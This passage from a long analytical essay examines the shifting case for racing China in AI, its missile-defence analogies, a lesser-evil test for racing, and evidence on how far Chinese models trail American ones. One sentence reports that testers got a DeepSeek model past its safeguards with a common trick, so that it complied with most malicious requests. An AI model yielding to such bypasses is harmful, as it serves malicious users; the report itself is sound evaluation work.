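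A second account attributes support for these programmes to contractors and congressional districts. If it is right, support should follow jobs, and members of Congress should protect programmes the military no longer wants. Golden Dome creates such interests early. Twelve contractors have passed the first stage of a competition to build space-based interceptors, for which the Space Force expects to pay $3.2 billion in prizes. But two cases seem to count against the account. People near Chicago objected to a Sentinel site, and in November 2026 Republican-led Senate appropriators cut the Golden Dome request from $17.5 billion to $9.4 billion, according to the Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations*. The cut is the weaker evidence of the two, because the committee was objecting to the administration's reliance on a separate budget bill, which it called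 a threat to the programme's success, as Lawrence (2026) reports in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*.

Honest hedging is a more charitable explanation. Weapons take many years to build and intelligence is often wrong, so a careful official may keep a capability after the original threat fades. McNamara (1967), in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, said that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case". An honest hedge should cost much less than full deployment, and its owners should shrink it as the evidence improves. The reserve warheads of 1994 fit this description fairly well, since the reserve later shrank with the rest of the stockpile. GPALS fits it poorly, since the CBO's research option cost about a third as much as GPALS. An AI developer that calls its programme a hedge while training more dangerous systems at full speed resembles GPALS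 more than the research option.

Worst-case planning can also sustain a race when both sides do it, because each side's preparations make the other's worst case worse. This can happen even when officials are entirely honest.

The last possibility is that new threats are real. If so, people who gain nothing from the programme should be able to confirm them, and the programme's design and size should change to match. North Korea's missiles can be confirmed this way. So can China's nuclear build-up, since Pentagon estimates of China's warhead stockpile rose from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024, and independent researchers found new missile silos in satellite images. But a real threat doesn't show that a particular programme would counter it. Outsiders can't yet check whether Golden Dome would, partly because the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on its design.

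The best period for comparing these explanations is 1990 to 1994, when the main threat shrank fastest. Missile defence funding rose under one president and was cut under the next, although Russia's capabilities changed little between the two decisions. The threat alone can't explain the increase, which came as the threat was shrinking, and bureaucratic interest alone can't explain the cut. This suggests that organisations can keep a programme going for a few years after its original reason has gone, but that a change of political leadership can stop them.

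### Programmes that ended

Missile defence shows how a programme's reasons can change, but it is a poor guide to how often they do, since people study it partly because it survived. Suppose 20 programmes lose the threat that first justified them, and 15 close while five continue for new reasons. A historian who picks famous long-lived programmes will find that all five changed their reasons, and may conclude that programmes nearly always outlast their original threats, when only one in four did.

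The closed programmes are easy to miss because they leave few controversies behind. By the mid-1970s the Army had shut almost all of the anti-aircraft missile batteries around American cities, because the expected fleet of Soviet bombers had never appeared and missiles had become the larger danger. People arguing about whether military programmes can end seldom mention these batteries, or the mobile missile and other weapons cancelled in the early 1990s.

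Counting is also hard because it depends on what one calls a programme. Missile defence has survived since 1984 if it is counted as one organisation, but most of the individual weapons SDI designed never entered service. According to the editors' introduction to Reagan's *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security* (1983), spending on SDI had exceeded $60 billion by the end of the century without producing a working system.

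## Changing reasons for accelerating AI since 2017

Unlike advocates of missile defence, advocates of faster AI have mostly cited one foreign enemy since 2017, China, but they have kept changing their account of the harm it might do. Before 2017, the rival was an American company.

### From Google to China

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop advanced AI anyway, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. That December they and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit meant to benefit everyone. Altman was already making a lesser-evil argument. It shares its first premise with the later argument about China, that the rival will build advanced AI whatever one does.

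In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race back to that year. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. In September Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. People still quote the remark to show what is at stake, though he added that nobody should have a monopoly. Russia soon disappeared from most versions of the argument without explanation.

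According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials in the same year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Google was still a powerful competitor, so the Chinese threat was an additional reason to race, not a replacement for the first.

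Mark Zuckerberg made a different argument about China in April 2018, when he testified to the Senate about Facebook's handling of user data. He warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave Americans behind their Chinese competitors. His notes for the hearing, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), described American technology companies as a "key asset for America" and included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The harm he described was mostly commercial. Two years earlier, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square in a publicity stunt meant to please the Chinese government.

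By 2021 military danger had become the most prominent reason for accelerating AI. The National Security Commission on AI, a government panel chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared and that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, more federal research money and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The commission was still worried about commercial competition, because it treated industry and defence as parts of one contest.

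### From careful development to a race for AGI

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, recorded in 2025, Amodei gave two reasons for leaving. He and his colleagues had noticed that AI systems improved predictably with more computing power and data, and they expected this to have serious effects on the economy and national security. They also thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking the need for care seriously enough. Amodei didn't mention a foreign rival in this explanation, although his foreign-policy audience would have welcomed it.

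Anthropic's early conduct fits his account. Shortly before ChatGPT came out, it held back its first Claude model for about six months, partly because its leaders weren't sure they wanted to "kick off a race". Any concerns they had about China at the time did not outweigh their reasons for waiting.

Soon afterwards, competition with foreign rivals became part of the public argument. In written testimony to Congress in July 2023, Amodei said that pausing American AI development would give the technology's power to "adversaries who do not share our values". Safety was still a reason for Anthropic to exist, but it now had to be compatible with staying ahead. The Cairo Review describes a similar shift among policymakers, who worried in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI and later focused on China.

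The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Transformer reports that the idea then spread in Washington that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever had it first permanent dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known version of this argument in 2024. He claimed that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan-style programme, the kind of project Altman had attributed to China seven years earlier.

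The harm that accelerating AI was meant to prevent had grown from lost markets to permanent domination by a rival. Nobody had withdrawn the earlier reasons, but they had become less important, because a country that expects a rival to rule the world will worry less about its market share.

### DeepSeek, dominance and a lasting lead

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, on the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the model showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, which had hampered American companies with no regard for whether China would do the same. Amodei drew a different lesson, writing that DeepSeek's releases made export controls "even more existentially important", a line ChinaTalk quotes in its interview with him.

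In March, OpenAI advised the government on its forthcoming AI plan, warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", the target year in China's 2017 plan. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, with at least one in every policy proposal, including a request for looser copyright rules on training data. Google sent its own submission about a "global AI competition", and both companies objected to state AI laws. OpenAI's founders had wanted a counterweight to Google, but OpenAI no longer gave that reason, at least in its dealings with Washington, and both companies were now asking for similar help against the same foreign rival.

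The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, published in July 2025, opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. According to Sacks, winning now meant that the world would run on American technology. The Biden administration had feared that China would reach AGI first, but several Trump officials had stopped believing that AGI was near. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Some of these officials still wanted companies to go faster, and this is the clearest case in the record of people withdrawing an earlier reason for acceleration.

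Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) names the Chinese Communist Party as the rival and describes two main harms. Powerful AI could let authoritarian rulers automate repression, which until now has required people to watch and punish other people, and it could alter the military balance. The company wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and it warns that calling the competition a "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

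That warning departs from what Anthropic once told investors. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a pitch document in which the company said that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. By May 2026, Anthropic was writing that Chinese developers were not far behind. It had dropped the date without acknowledging the old forecast, but it still argues that an advantage in computing power compounds into a lasting lead.

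| Year | Who gave the reason | Rival | Harm to be averted | What happened to the earlier reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | OpenAI's founders | Google | one company reaching advanced AI first | none to replace |
| 2017 | Altman, to officials | China | a secret AGI project getting ahead | supplemented |
| 2018 | Zuckerberg | Chinese companies | lost innovation and market strength | none to replace |
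| 2020 | Anthropic's founders | OpenAI, in effect | careless development | none to replace |
| 2021 | National Security Commission on AI | China | military and technological inferiority | supplemented |
| 2024 | Aschenbrenner | China | permanent domination | supplemented |
| 2025 | OpenAI, to the government | China | autocratic AI prevailing | worry about Google forgotten |
| 2025 | Trump administration | China | a world running on Chinese technology | race to AGI withdrawn by some officials |
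| 2026 | Anthropic | Chinese Communist Party | automated repression and a changed military balance | safety kept; forecast of an uncatchable winner forgotten |

### What studies of the rhetoric have found

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, made the best-known criticism of this rhetoric in a 2025 paper called *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that US-associated actors "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the narrative. He is referring specifically to the narrative that China is racing to artificial superintelligence in order to dominate the world permanently. He doesn't deny that the US and China compete over technology, and he thinks it plausible that AI will at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

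Read narrowly, the claim is fairly well supported. China's AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the country's most comprehensive AI blueprint, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It is much harder to defend the looser claim that Americans invented the whole contest. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". More recently, the Chinese computer scientist Wen Gao described AI in the People's Daily as a commanding height in the competition among major powers. These statements describe a race for technology, though not specifically for superintelligence.

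In 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, including Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, studied technology companies as power brokers in American policy. They traced how these companies used the argument about China to seek export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. The article in Transformer by another of the co-authors draws on newspaper advertisements, industry papers, congressional testimony and interviews with China specialists. It also traces how people and money moved, for instance from investment firms into the Trump White House. One example is a website that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for during the fight over SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests of powerful models. The site carried the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

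This method is good at finding out who used the argument and what they wanted, but less good at showing what governments would have done without it. Researchers looking for appeals to China will find them, but may overlook companies that lobbied on other grounds or officials who ignored the appeals. The article also discloses that Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for two of the research groups that shaped Biden's policy and once gave OpenAI $30 million. The disclosure counts in the article's favor because it shows that the funder helped spread ideas the article criticises.

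*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) sorts statements from the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024 into recurring themes. One is "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies do necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. A speaker warned senators that adopting China's state-driven regulation would harm the public. The speaker used China as an example of bad regulation, and the warning would make sense even if nobody were racing. Using a fixed set of hearings makes the analysis easier to check but leaves out private lobbying, where the incentives may be different.

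Abiri, a law professor, examines what the AI race is used to argue for in speeches, hearings and companies' submissions to the government. He finds what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that would have put this idea into practice, but the ban never became law. Abiri accepts the goal of national security for the sake of argument, but rejects the premises that a lead will last, that regulation slows companies down much, and that going faster without rules makes the country safer.

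His case against the first premise is the strongest. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months, and a lead of a few months is a poor reason to permanently weaken safety rules. His case against the second is weaker because, as he notes, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI. Public texts also can't establish his claim that officials and companies use the argument "strategically", since someone who sincerely feared China would have written many of the same sentences.

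An executive can sincerely believe that the US and China are in an AI race and also benefit from saying so. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, a discussion from June 2026, one participant said that some people on both sides absolutely do see a race, but doubted that it drives most American policy. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the race framing a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it brings them government patronage.

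### The reply that China did catch up

Defenders of acceleration can say that their argument changed because China's AI capabilities grew. In 2017 no Chinese company was training anything like a modern frontier model. In 2025 Amodei called DeepSeek the first Chinese company able to go "toe to toe" with the leading American ones, and said that this worried him. The gap that Abiri uses as evidence that leads don't last is also evidence that China was gaining quickly. By 2025, people who had worried about carelessness in 2020 had good reason to worry about China as well.

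Sources disagree about how much of this progress was China's own. Anthropic says Chinese models are close to American ones largely because of smuggled or rented American chips and distillation, though it also credits Chinese researchers' talent. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation can improve models only so far. Chinese laboratories have published real innovations, and as many as half of the researchers represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022 were Chinese. If Brookings is right, China would remain a serious rival even if the United States stopped the distillation.

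American policy may also have made China more self-reliant. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) cites research suggesting that export controls spurred Chinese companies to replace foreign technology with their own. The study traces the growth of China's open AI models alongside the tightening of the controls. This correlation does not show that the controls caused the growth, and China already had policies favouring open-source AI before the controls tightened. Anthropic disputes that the controls made China more self-reliant in chips, noting that Beijing was spending heavily on them years before the controls and that China still lags.

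The reply explains the later record better than the earlier one. DeepSeek's success can't explain why Altman spoke of a Chinese Manhattan Project in 2017, or why Zuckerberg invoked Chinese competition in 2018. They might have been forecasting, and strong Chinese companies did emerge. But Altman reportedly described a project that had already begun. A state-led effort on that scale would need centralised computing power, and Transformer finds that even now the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise it.

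A growing American lead should weaken the argument for urgency, but the argument has been made both when China was catching up and when it was falling behind. In early 2025, after a Chinese company had drawn close, Amodei concluded that export controls mattered more than ever. In May 2026, Anthropic judged that the gap in computing power was widening, and concluded that the United States had a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to secure its lead. Both conclusions can be correct, because a lead in computing power is different from a lead in models, and the models were still close. Trump's aim of keeping a lead can also justify urgency in either situation.

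In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition and its risks are real but questions the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins for good. A stronger Chinese AI industry makes competition more intense, but it doesn't show that the first to reach AGI would stay ahead permanently. It therefore supports the commercial and military reasons for racing better than it supports the claim about permanent domination.

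### The tests for pretext, company by company

The four tests used earlier for the bombing of Germany and the atomic bomb concern when a new reason appears, how it affects the programme, how strong a reason it would be to start from nothing, and who gives it. Most of the companies added reasons without dropping old ones, so suspicious changes of reason are rarer in this record than in the history of missile defence.

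OpenAI was using the argument about China by 2017, long before anyone could say that its first reason had failed. That would normally count in its favor. But OpenAI made the argument while asking for billions of dollars, and it reportedly described a Chinese project for which there is still little evidence. Its early use of the argument therefore looks more like the British air staff's enthusiasm for bombing in 1918 than like Churchill's promise to Stalin.

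The requests OpenAI made in 2025 don't fit its new reason, competition with China, especially well. Faster data centre construction, looser copyright rules and fewer state laws would help OpenAI whether or not China was racing. Anything that speeds up American AI does help against China, but that argument would support any request that had this effect.

The China argument is also a weak reason for founding OpenAI. If the aim was for America to lead, an American company, Google, was already leading. A second company can make a national lead more secure in case the first falls behind. But when several American companies are racing, one of them leaving would change China's chance of winning much less than all of them stopping would. Under the lesser-evil test, a small change in that chance can justify only a small added danger. The same problem applies to every American company that cites China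 as its reason to race, including Anthropic.

Anthropic does better on timing. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he had long thought it very important to keep the United States ahead, and that this was "just the first time I'm talking about it". He had already raised the danger publicly in his 2023 testimony, well before DeepSeek's success, which helps his case but makes the remark inaccurate.

Anthropic's policy also changed in a way that is consistent with the stated reason. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its adversary back, and that holding it back leaves more time for care. He suggested that with a two-year lead, companies might spend six months making their systems safe. Someone who wanted only an excuse for speed would have little reason to prefer chip controls. But Anthropic loses little from the controls, because it buys chips and doesn't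 sell them, and the controls hamper some of its competitors.

Amodei also said the race might change if someone demonstrated truly convincingly that AI was imminently dangerous to civilisation. He told people who wanted a pause that producing such evidence should be their "number one task". This sets a point at which his case for racing would end, but it puts the burden on critics to prove danger rather than on developers to prove safety. He later moved some of that burden onto developers in his essays of autumn 2026.

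Outside sources partly confirm the harms Anthropic describes. Its account of surveillance in Xinjiang matches an extensive public record. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. This result supports the worry about careless rivals, though the center isn't neutral between the two countries and the result concerns misuse by customers, not loss of control.

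**Meta** has the weakest record of the companies examined here. It has used its argument about China to resist limits on facial recognition, the break-up of Facebook and then, through the Meta-funded American Edge Project, state AI laws. Walzer complained that the reasons for the Iraq war kept changing while the conclusion stayed the same. Meta instead gives the same reason against each new proposal to restrain it, which is that the proposal would help China. The public record doesn't show what Zuckerberg believed, but it is hard to find a case in which his concern about China led Meta to give anything up.

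Google changed its programme in February 2025, when it dropped a 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons. Its executives wrote at the time that "democracies should lead" in AI. The change fits a concern about hostile states, but it also let Google compete for military contracts, so it is weak evidence of whether the company's motive was sincere or commercial.

The new reason would have justified founding military suppliers such as Palantir and Scale AI, which has supplied AI to the Pentagon, because such companies exist to arm a country against its rivals. But they also profit directly from it, which makes them less reliable judges of it. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and his company received a $249 million defence contract in 2022. After Trump's inauguration in 2025, he bought a full-page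 newspaper advertisement saying that America must win "the AI War". People with no contracts at stake can at least check his claim about Chinese spending.

Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", and so opposes export controls. Anthropic also names China as the rival but wants the controls tightened. At least one of them is wrong about what the rivalry requires, and each has recommended the policy that suits its business. Officials deciding whether to allow chip sales to China therefore can't learn much from a company's fear of China. They need evidence about how the sales would affect Chinese AI, preferably from people who neither sell chips nor compete with the buyers.

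## How to judge that a rival's programme no longer justifies racing

Officials who can't rely on a company's fear of China need another way to judge the Chinese programme. They have to decide what evidence would show that it no longer justifies a race, who has to provide that evidence, and how sure they need to be.

### What someone would have to show

In the base case, racing adds five percentage points of risk, which are given a weight of 7.5, and a rival victory is given a weight of 40. Racing therefore passes the lesser-evil test only while it cuts the rival's chance of winning by more than 18.75 points (7.5 divided by 40). The base case assumed a cut of 20 points, from 0.30 to 0.10, which is only 1.25 points above that threshold.

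Critics can establish that racing is no longer justified by showing that stopping would raise the rival's chance of winning by less than 18.75 percentage points, even if the rival is still trying to win. If the rival would have less than an 18.75 percent chance after a stop, racing can't be justified, because it can't reduce that chance below zero.

The more risk racing adds, the more it must reduce the rival's chance of winning to be justified. Each added point of risk requires a cut of more than 3.75 points in that chance. A careful developer that adds two points of risk must cut it by more than 7.5 points. A careless one that adds ten must cut it by more than 37.5, which is more than the rival's chance of winning in the base case. The same news about China could therefore end the case for racing for one developer but not for another.

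### How far one finding should move an observer

Suppose an observer thinks the rival's programme is equally likely to be active or stalled. If it is active, the rival has a 0.50 chance of winning if one stops and 0.15 if one races. If it is stalled, the chances are 0.10 and 0.05. Averaging these gives the base case, 0.30 and 0.10, in which the case for racing narrowly passes.

The observer then learns something that is true of 80 percent of stalled programmes and 20 percent of active ones, perhaps that the rival's best laboratory has cancelled its largest training run for lack of chips. Out of 50 stalled and 50 active programmes, 40 stalled and 10 active ones would fit this evidence, so the probability of a stall rises from 50 to 80 percent. Racing now cuts the rival's chance of winning by 11 points and averts only 4.4 in expected harm, well short of 7.5.

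With these figures, racing is no longer justified once the observer puts the chance of a stall above about 54 percent, which is far from certainty. But if a proper search shows that the laboratory has cancelled nothing, the observer must also accept that the chance of a stall falls to 20 percent and the case for racing becomes much stronger.

A second finding of the same quality would raise the probability of a stall from 80 to 94 percent if it came from a separate source. If it only repeated the first finding, the probability would stay at 80 percent. If it were equally likely to be a repeat or independent, the probability would be about 86 percent. Similarly, ten newspaper articles that quote one anonymous official provide roughly as much evidence as that official's statement alone.

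### Who has to prove it

General Groves put the burden of proof on those who favoured stopping. He wanted near certainty of the kind the Alsos mission later supplied, a standard critics can hardly ever meet.

Racing until one is 95 percent certain that a rival has stalled also counts the stakes twice, because the test already includes the harm of the rival's victory. Just before reaching that certainty, an observer who followed this rule would be running a danger weighted at 7.5 to avert about 2.6 in expected harm.

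The alternative is to put the burden of proof on those who impose the risk, because most of the people a race endangers never agreed to it. Governments and developers also have the best evidence about the rival and about their own systems, including documents that critics aren't allowed to see.

The objection to placing a strict burden of proof on the racing government is that a rival may hide its work well, so the burden could force the government to stop when it knew least. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Western intelligence agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme, and inspectors later found that it was much more advanced than the agencies had thought.

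That is a reason to keep the standard of proof modest, but not to shift the burden. A government that wants to race should have to show that stopping would probably raise the rival's chance by more than the threshold. It should have to show this to people who don't gain from the race, with security clearances if necessary, and to do so again every few months, because AI capabilities change much faster than missile forces did.

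### Two estimates that were wrong

American fears of a "missile gap" began after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. In 1958 American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In June 1961 the agencies still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers. By September, using photographs from reconnaissance satellites, they had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25, though the real number was about four.

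The United States went on building, and by 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 656 missiles on submarines. McNamara conceded that year that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union did deploy more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by the end of the decade, which defenders of the build-up could cite in its favour. McNamara thought the Soviet deployment was partly a reaction to the American programme.

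The October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons was wrong in a different way. American agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, including perhaps 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents. United Nations inspectors returned that November and had carried out more than 700 inspections by March 2003 without finding stockpiles. The United States invaded anyway, and its own investigators concluded in 2004 that the stockpiles had not existed.

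A presidential commission reported in 2005 that analysts had in effect required proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. Much of the evidence on mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up. American defence intelligence circulated almost 100 reports from him.

The weapons inspections in Iraq should have changed more minds than they did. Suppose an official was 90 percent sure that Iraq had stockpiles, and inspectors had an 80 percent chance of finding any that existed. After they found nothing, the official should have been only about 64 percent sure.

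Some officials dissented in both cases. In 1961 the Air Force, which would operate the new American missiles, wrongly insisted on a higher estimate of Soviet missile numbers. In 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau, which had no weapons programme to protect, correctly doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they support asking what a dissenter stands to gain.

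### How far behind China is

In December 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers trailed the American frontier by about 6 to 7 months, and that they would trail it by 13 to 14 months without the advantages of following American companies closely. The first figure rests mainly on work by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, and the second on an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank.

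Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each model. For every day since 2023, it calculates how long the best American model has scored higher than the best Chinese one available that day, treating scores within one point as equal. A Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4 was released. In mid-December 2025 no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April, so the gap was about eight months. Over the period, the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months and averaged seven.

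Later estimates of the gap fall on both sides of that average. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK AI Security Institute found that China's best open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched closed American models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. But in late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the gap might be growing to as much as nine months. Washington had tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and one of them, Zhipu, had reportedly delayed its releases.

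As ChinaTalk describes IFP's method, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, IFP calculates that this should produce a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months for each of the four doublings in 16. IFP then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's published experiments, that distillation lets Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months. That equals two doublings, which 80,000 Hours describes as equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

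American companies now spend more than half of their computing resources on reinforcement learning and related methods. Distillation would help a follower a great deal because the follower can skip the trial and error and train on the solutions. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it learned from 800,000 examples generated by the company's most powerful model.

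The scale has grown too. In April 2026 the policy researcher Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Anthropic had detected three Chinese companies using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. By September Anthropic had reported more than 180 million messages in five months.

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", a cycling term for saving energy by riding close behind the leader. Distillation is one form of it. Chinese companies can also wait for training data and simulated tasks to become cheap, adopt methods that American companies have already proven, and learn from gossip or theft. ChinaTalk therefore thinks drafting is worth somewhat more than IFP's 6.5 months.

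The weakest step in IFP's method is converting an advantage in computing power into months of lead. In November 2025 Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equated a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, whereas IFP's rate would give about 11 months. The size of the advantage is also uncertain. The technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models put it at 10 to 100 times, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. At IFP's rate, this implies a lead of 11 to 22 months before any drafting.

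ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours both take the 13-month figure from the same IFP calculation, so they count as one source. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. That agrees with IFP, though he may be drawing on some of the same scarce evidence.

| Source | What it compares | China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | best Chinese and American models on a combined index | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
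| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Chinese open-weight and American closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | the same, after tighter controls | up to 9 months |
| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | best public models | 6 to 7 months |
| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | the same, without drafting | 13 to 14 months |

### What public benchmarks miss

Public scores cover only released models, so a secret Chinese project would not appear in them. Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk would add about two months to Epoch's average.

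Such a project would still need chips, and those are harder to hide. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies get most of their American computing power by renting it, largely in Malaysia and Singapore. Sales and rental records are a different kind of evidence from test scores, so an observer learns more from finding that the two agree than from another benchmark.

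Results also depend on who runs the test and which test they choose. SPAR (2026) found that developers' own scores averaged five percentage points higher than independent ones. The bias was about the same for American and Chinese companies, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. But the measured gap varied nearly fivefold between metrics.

Moonshot, a Beijing company, claimed that its Kimi K3 model was comparable to the best American ones. A joint American and British government assessment found it closer to six months behind in hacking ability, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports.

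A single ranking goes out of date quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, on one widely used index, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American model scored 65. The index had recently changed its tests in ways that slightly hurt Chinese models, so some of that gap may not be new.

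All these figures are also backward-looking. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Published gaps are nearly always of the first kind. Someone deciding whether to race needs an estimate of the second, for a world in which the leader has slowed down.

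The country with the best model also may not win. Astral Codex Ten argues that China is most likely to dominate applications, because it already outdoes America in most advanced manufacturing. A country with slightly older AI in thousands of drones and robots might be more dangerous than one with newer AI in data centres. If so, racing to train better models would do little to reduce the danger, and estimates of how many months apart the two countries' models are would matter less to both sides of the argument.

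### What China intends

A rival may fail to catch up because it isn't trying or because it can't. A government can change its aims almost at once, but Chinese planners reportedly expect to need about ten years to match American chip production. A case for stopping is therefore safer if it rests on China's weakness than if it rests on China's apparent lack of interest in racing.

There is good evidence that Chinese leaders want to succeed in AI. Johnson (2025) reports that Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Johnson reads an ambition for general AI into Xi's speeches even where Xi didn't use the term. The Chinese scholar Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, thinks China is pursuing specialised systems with practical returns, while Americans seek a moment when machines surpass people. Astral Codex Ten agrees with Di and argues that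 a government which believed in superintelligence would not be so relaxed about being a year or two behind.

Chinese experts have rejected the idea of slowing down. At a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a state-linked AI strategy institute, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, and called for mandatory incident reporting.

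These remarks are weaker evidence of a race than they seem. The speakers were answering American executives, one of whom openly wants China to stay behind. A country with no plan to race to build superintelligence would probably refuse such a proposal too. Gao's exception also covers some of the systems that worry Western researchers most.

On 16 November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But the article didn't call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

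An observer should update only slightly on the published warning, because a government can easily issue one whatever its intentions. Suppose such a warning would appear in 60 percent of the cases where Beijing was seriously reconsidering its pace and 40 percent of those where it wasn't. Someone who had thought the two cases equally likely would then put the chance that Beijing was seriously reconsidering at only 60 percent.

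Chinese companies talk openly about recursive self-improvement. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the concept a very plain idea. jacquesthibs's impression is that the companies believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, which would explain why they discuss self-improvement as ordinary engineering. Their disbelief wouldn't make the work less dangerous, because a laboratory can start a process that goes further than it expects.

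What governments give up is more informative. In January 2026 Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off, to protect the domestic chip industry. A government sprinting to superintelligence would probably have taken the chips, while one planning for a decade of competition might well refuse them. A rival of the second kind leaves more time for safety work. Chinese companies then bought more than a million gaming and design graphics cards to use for AI, so they may be in more of a hurry than their government.

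### A follower that depends on the leader

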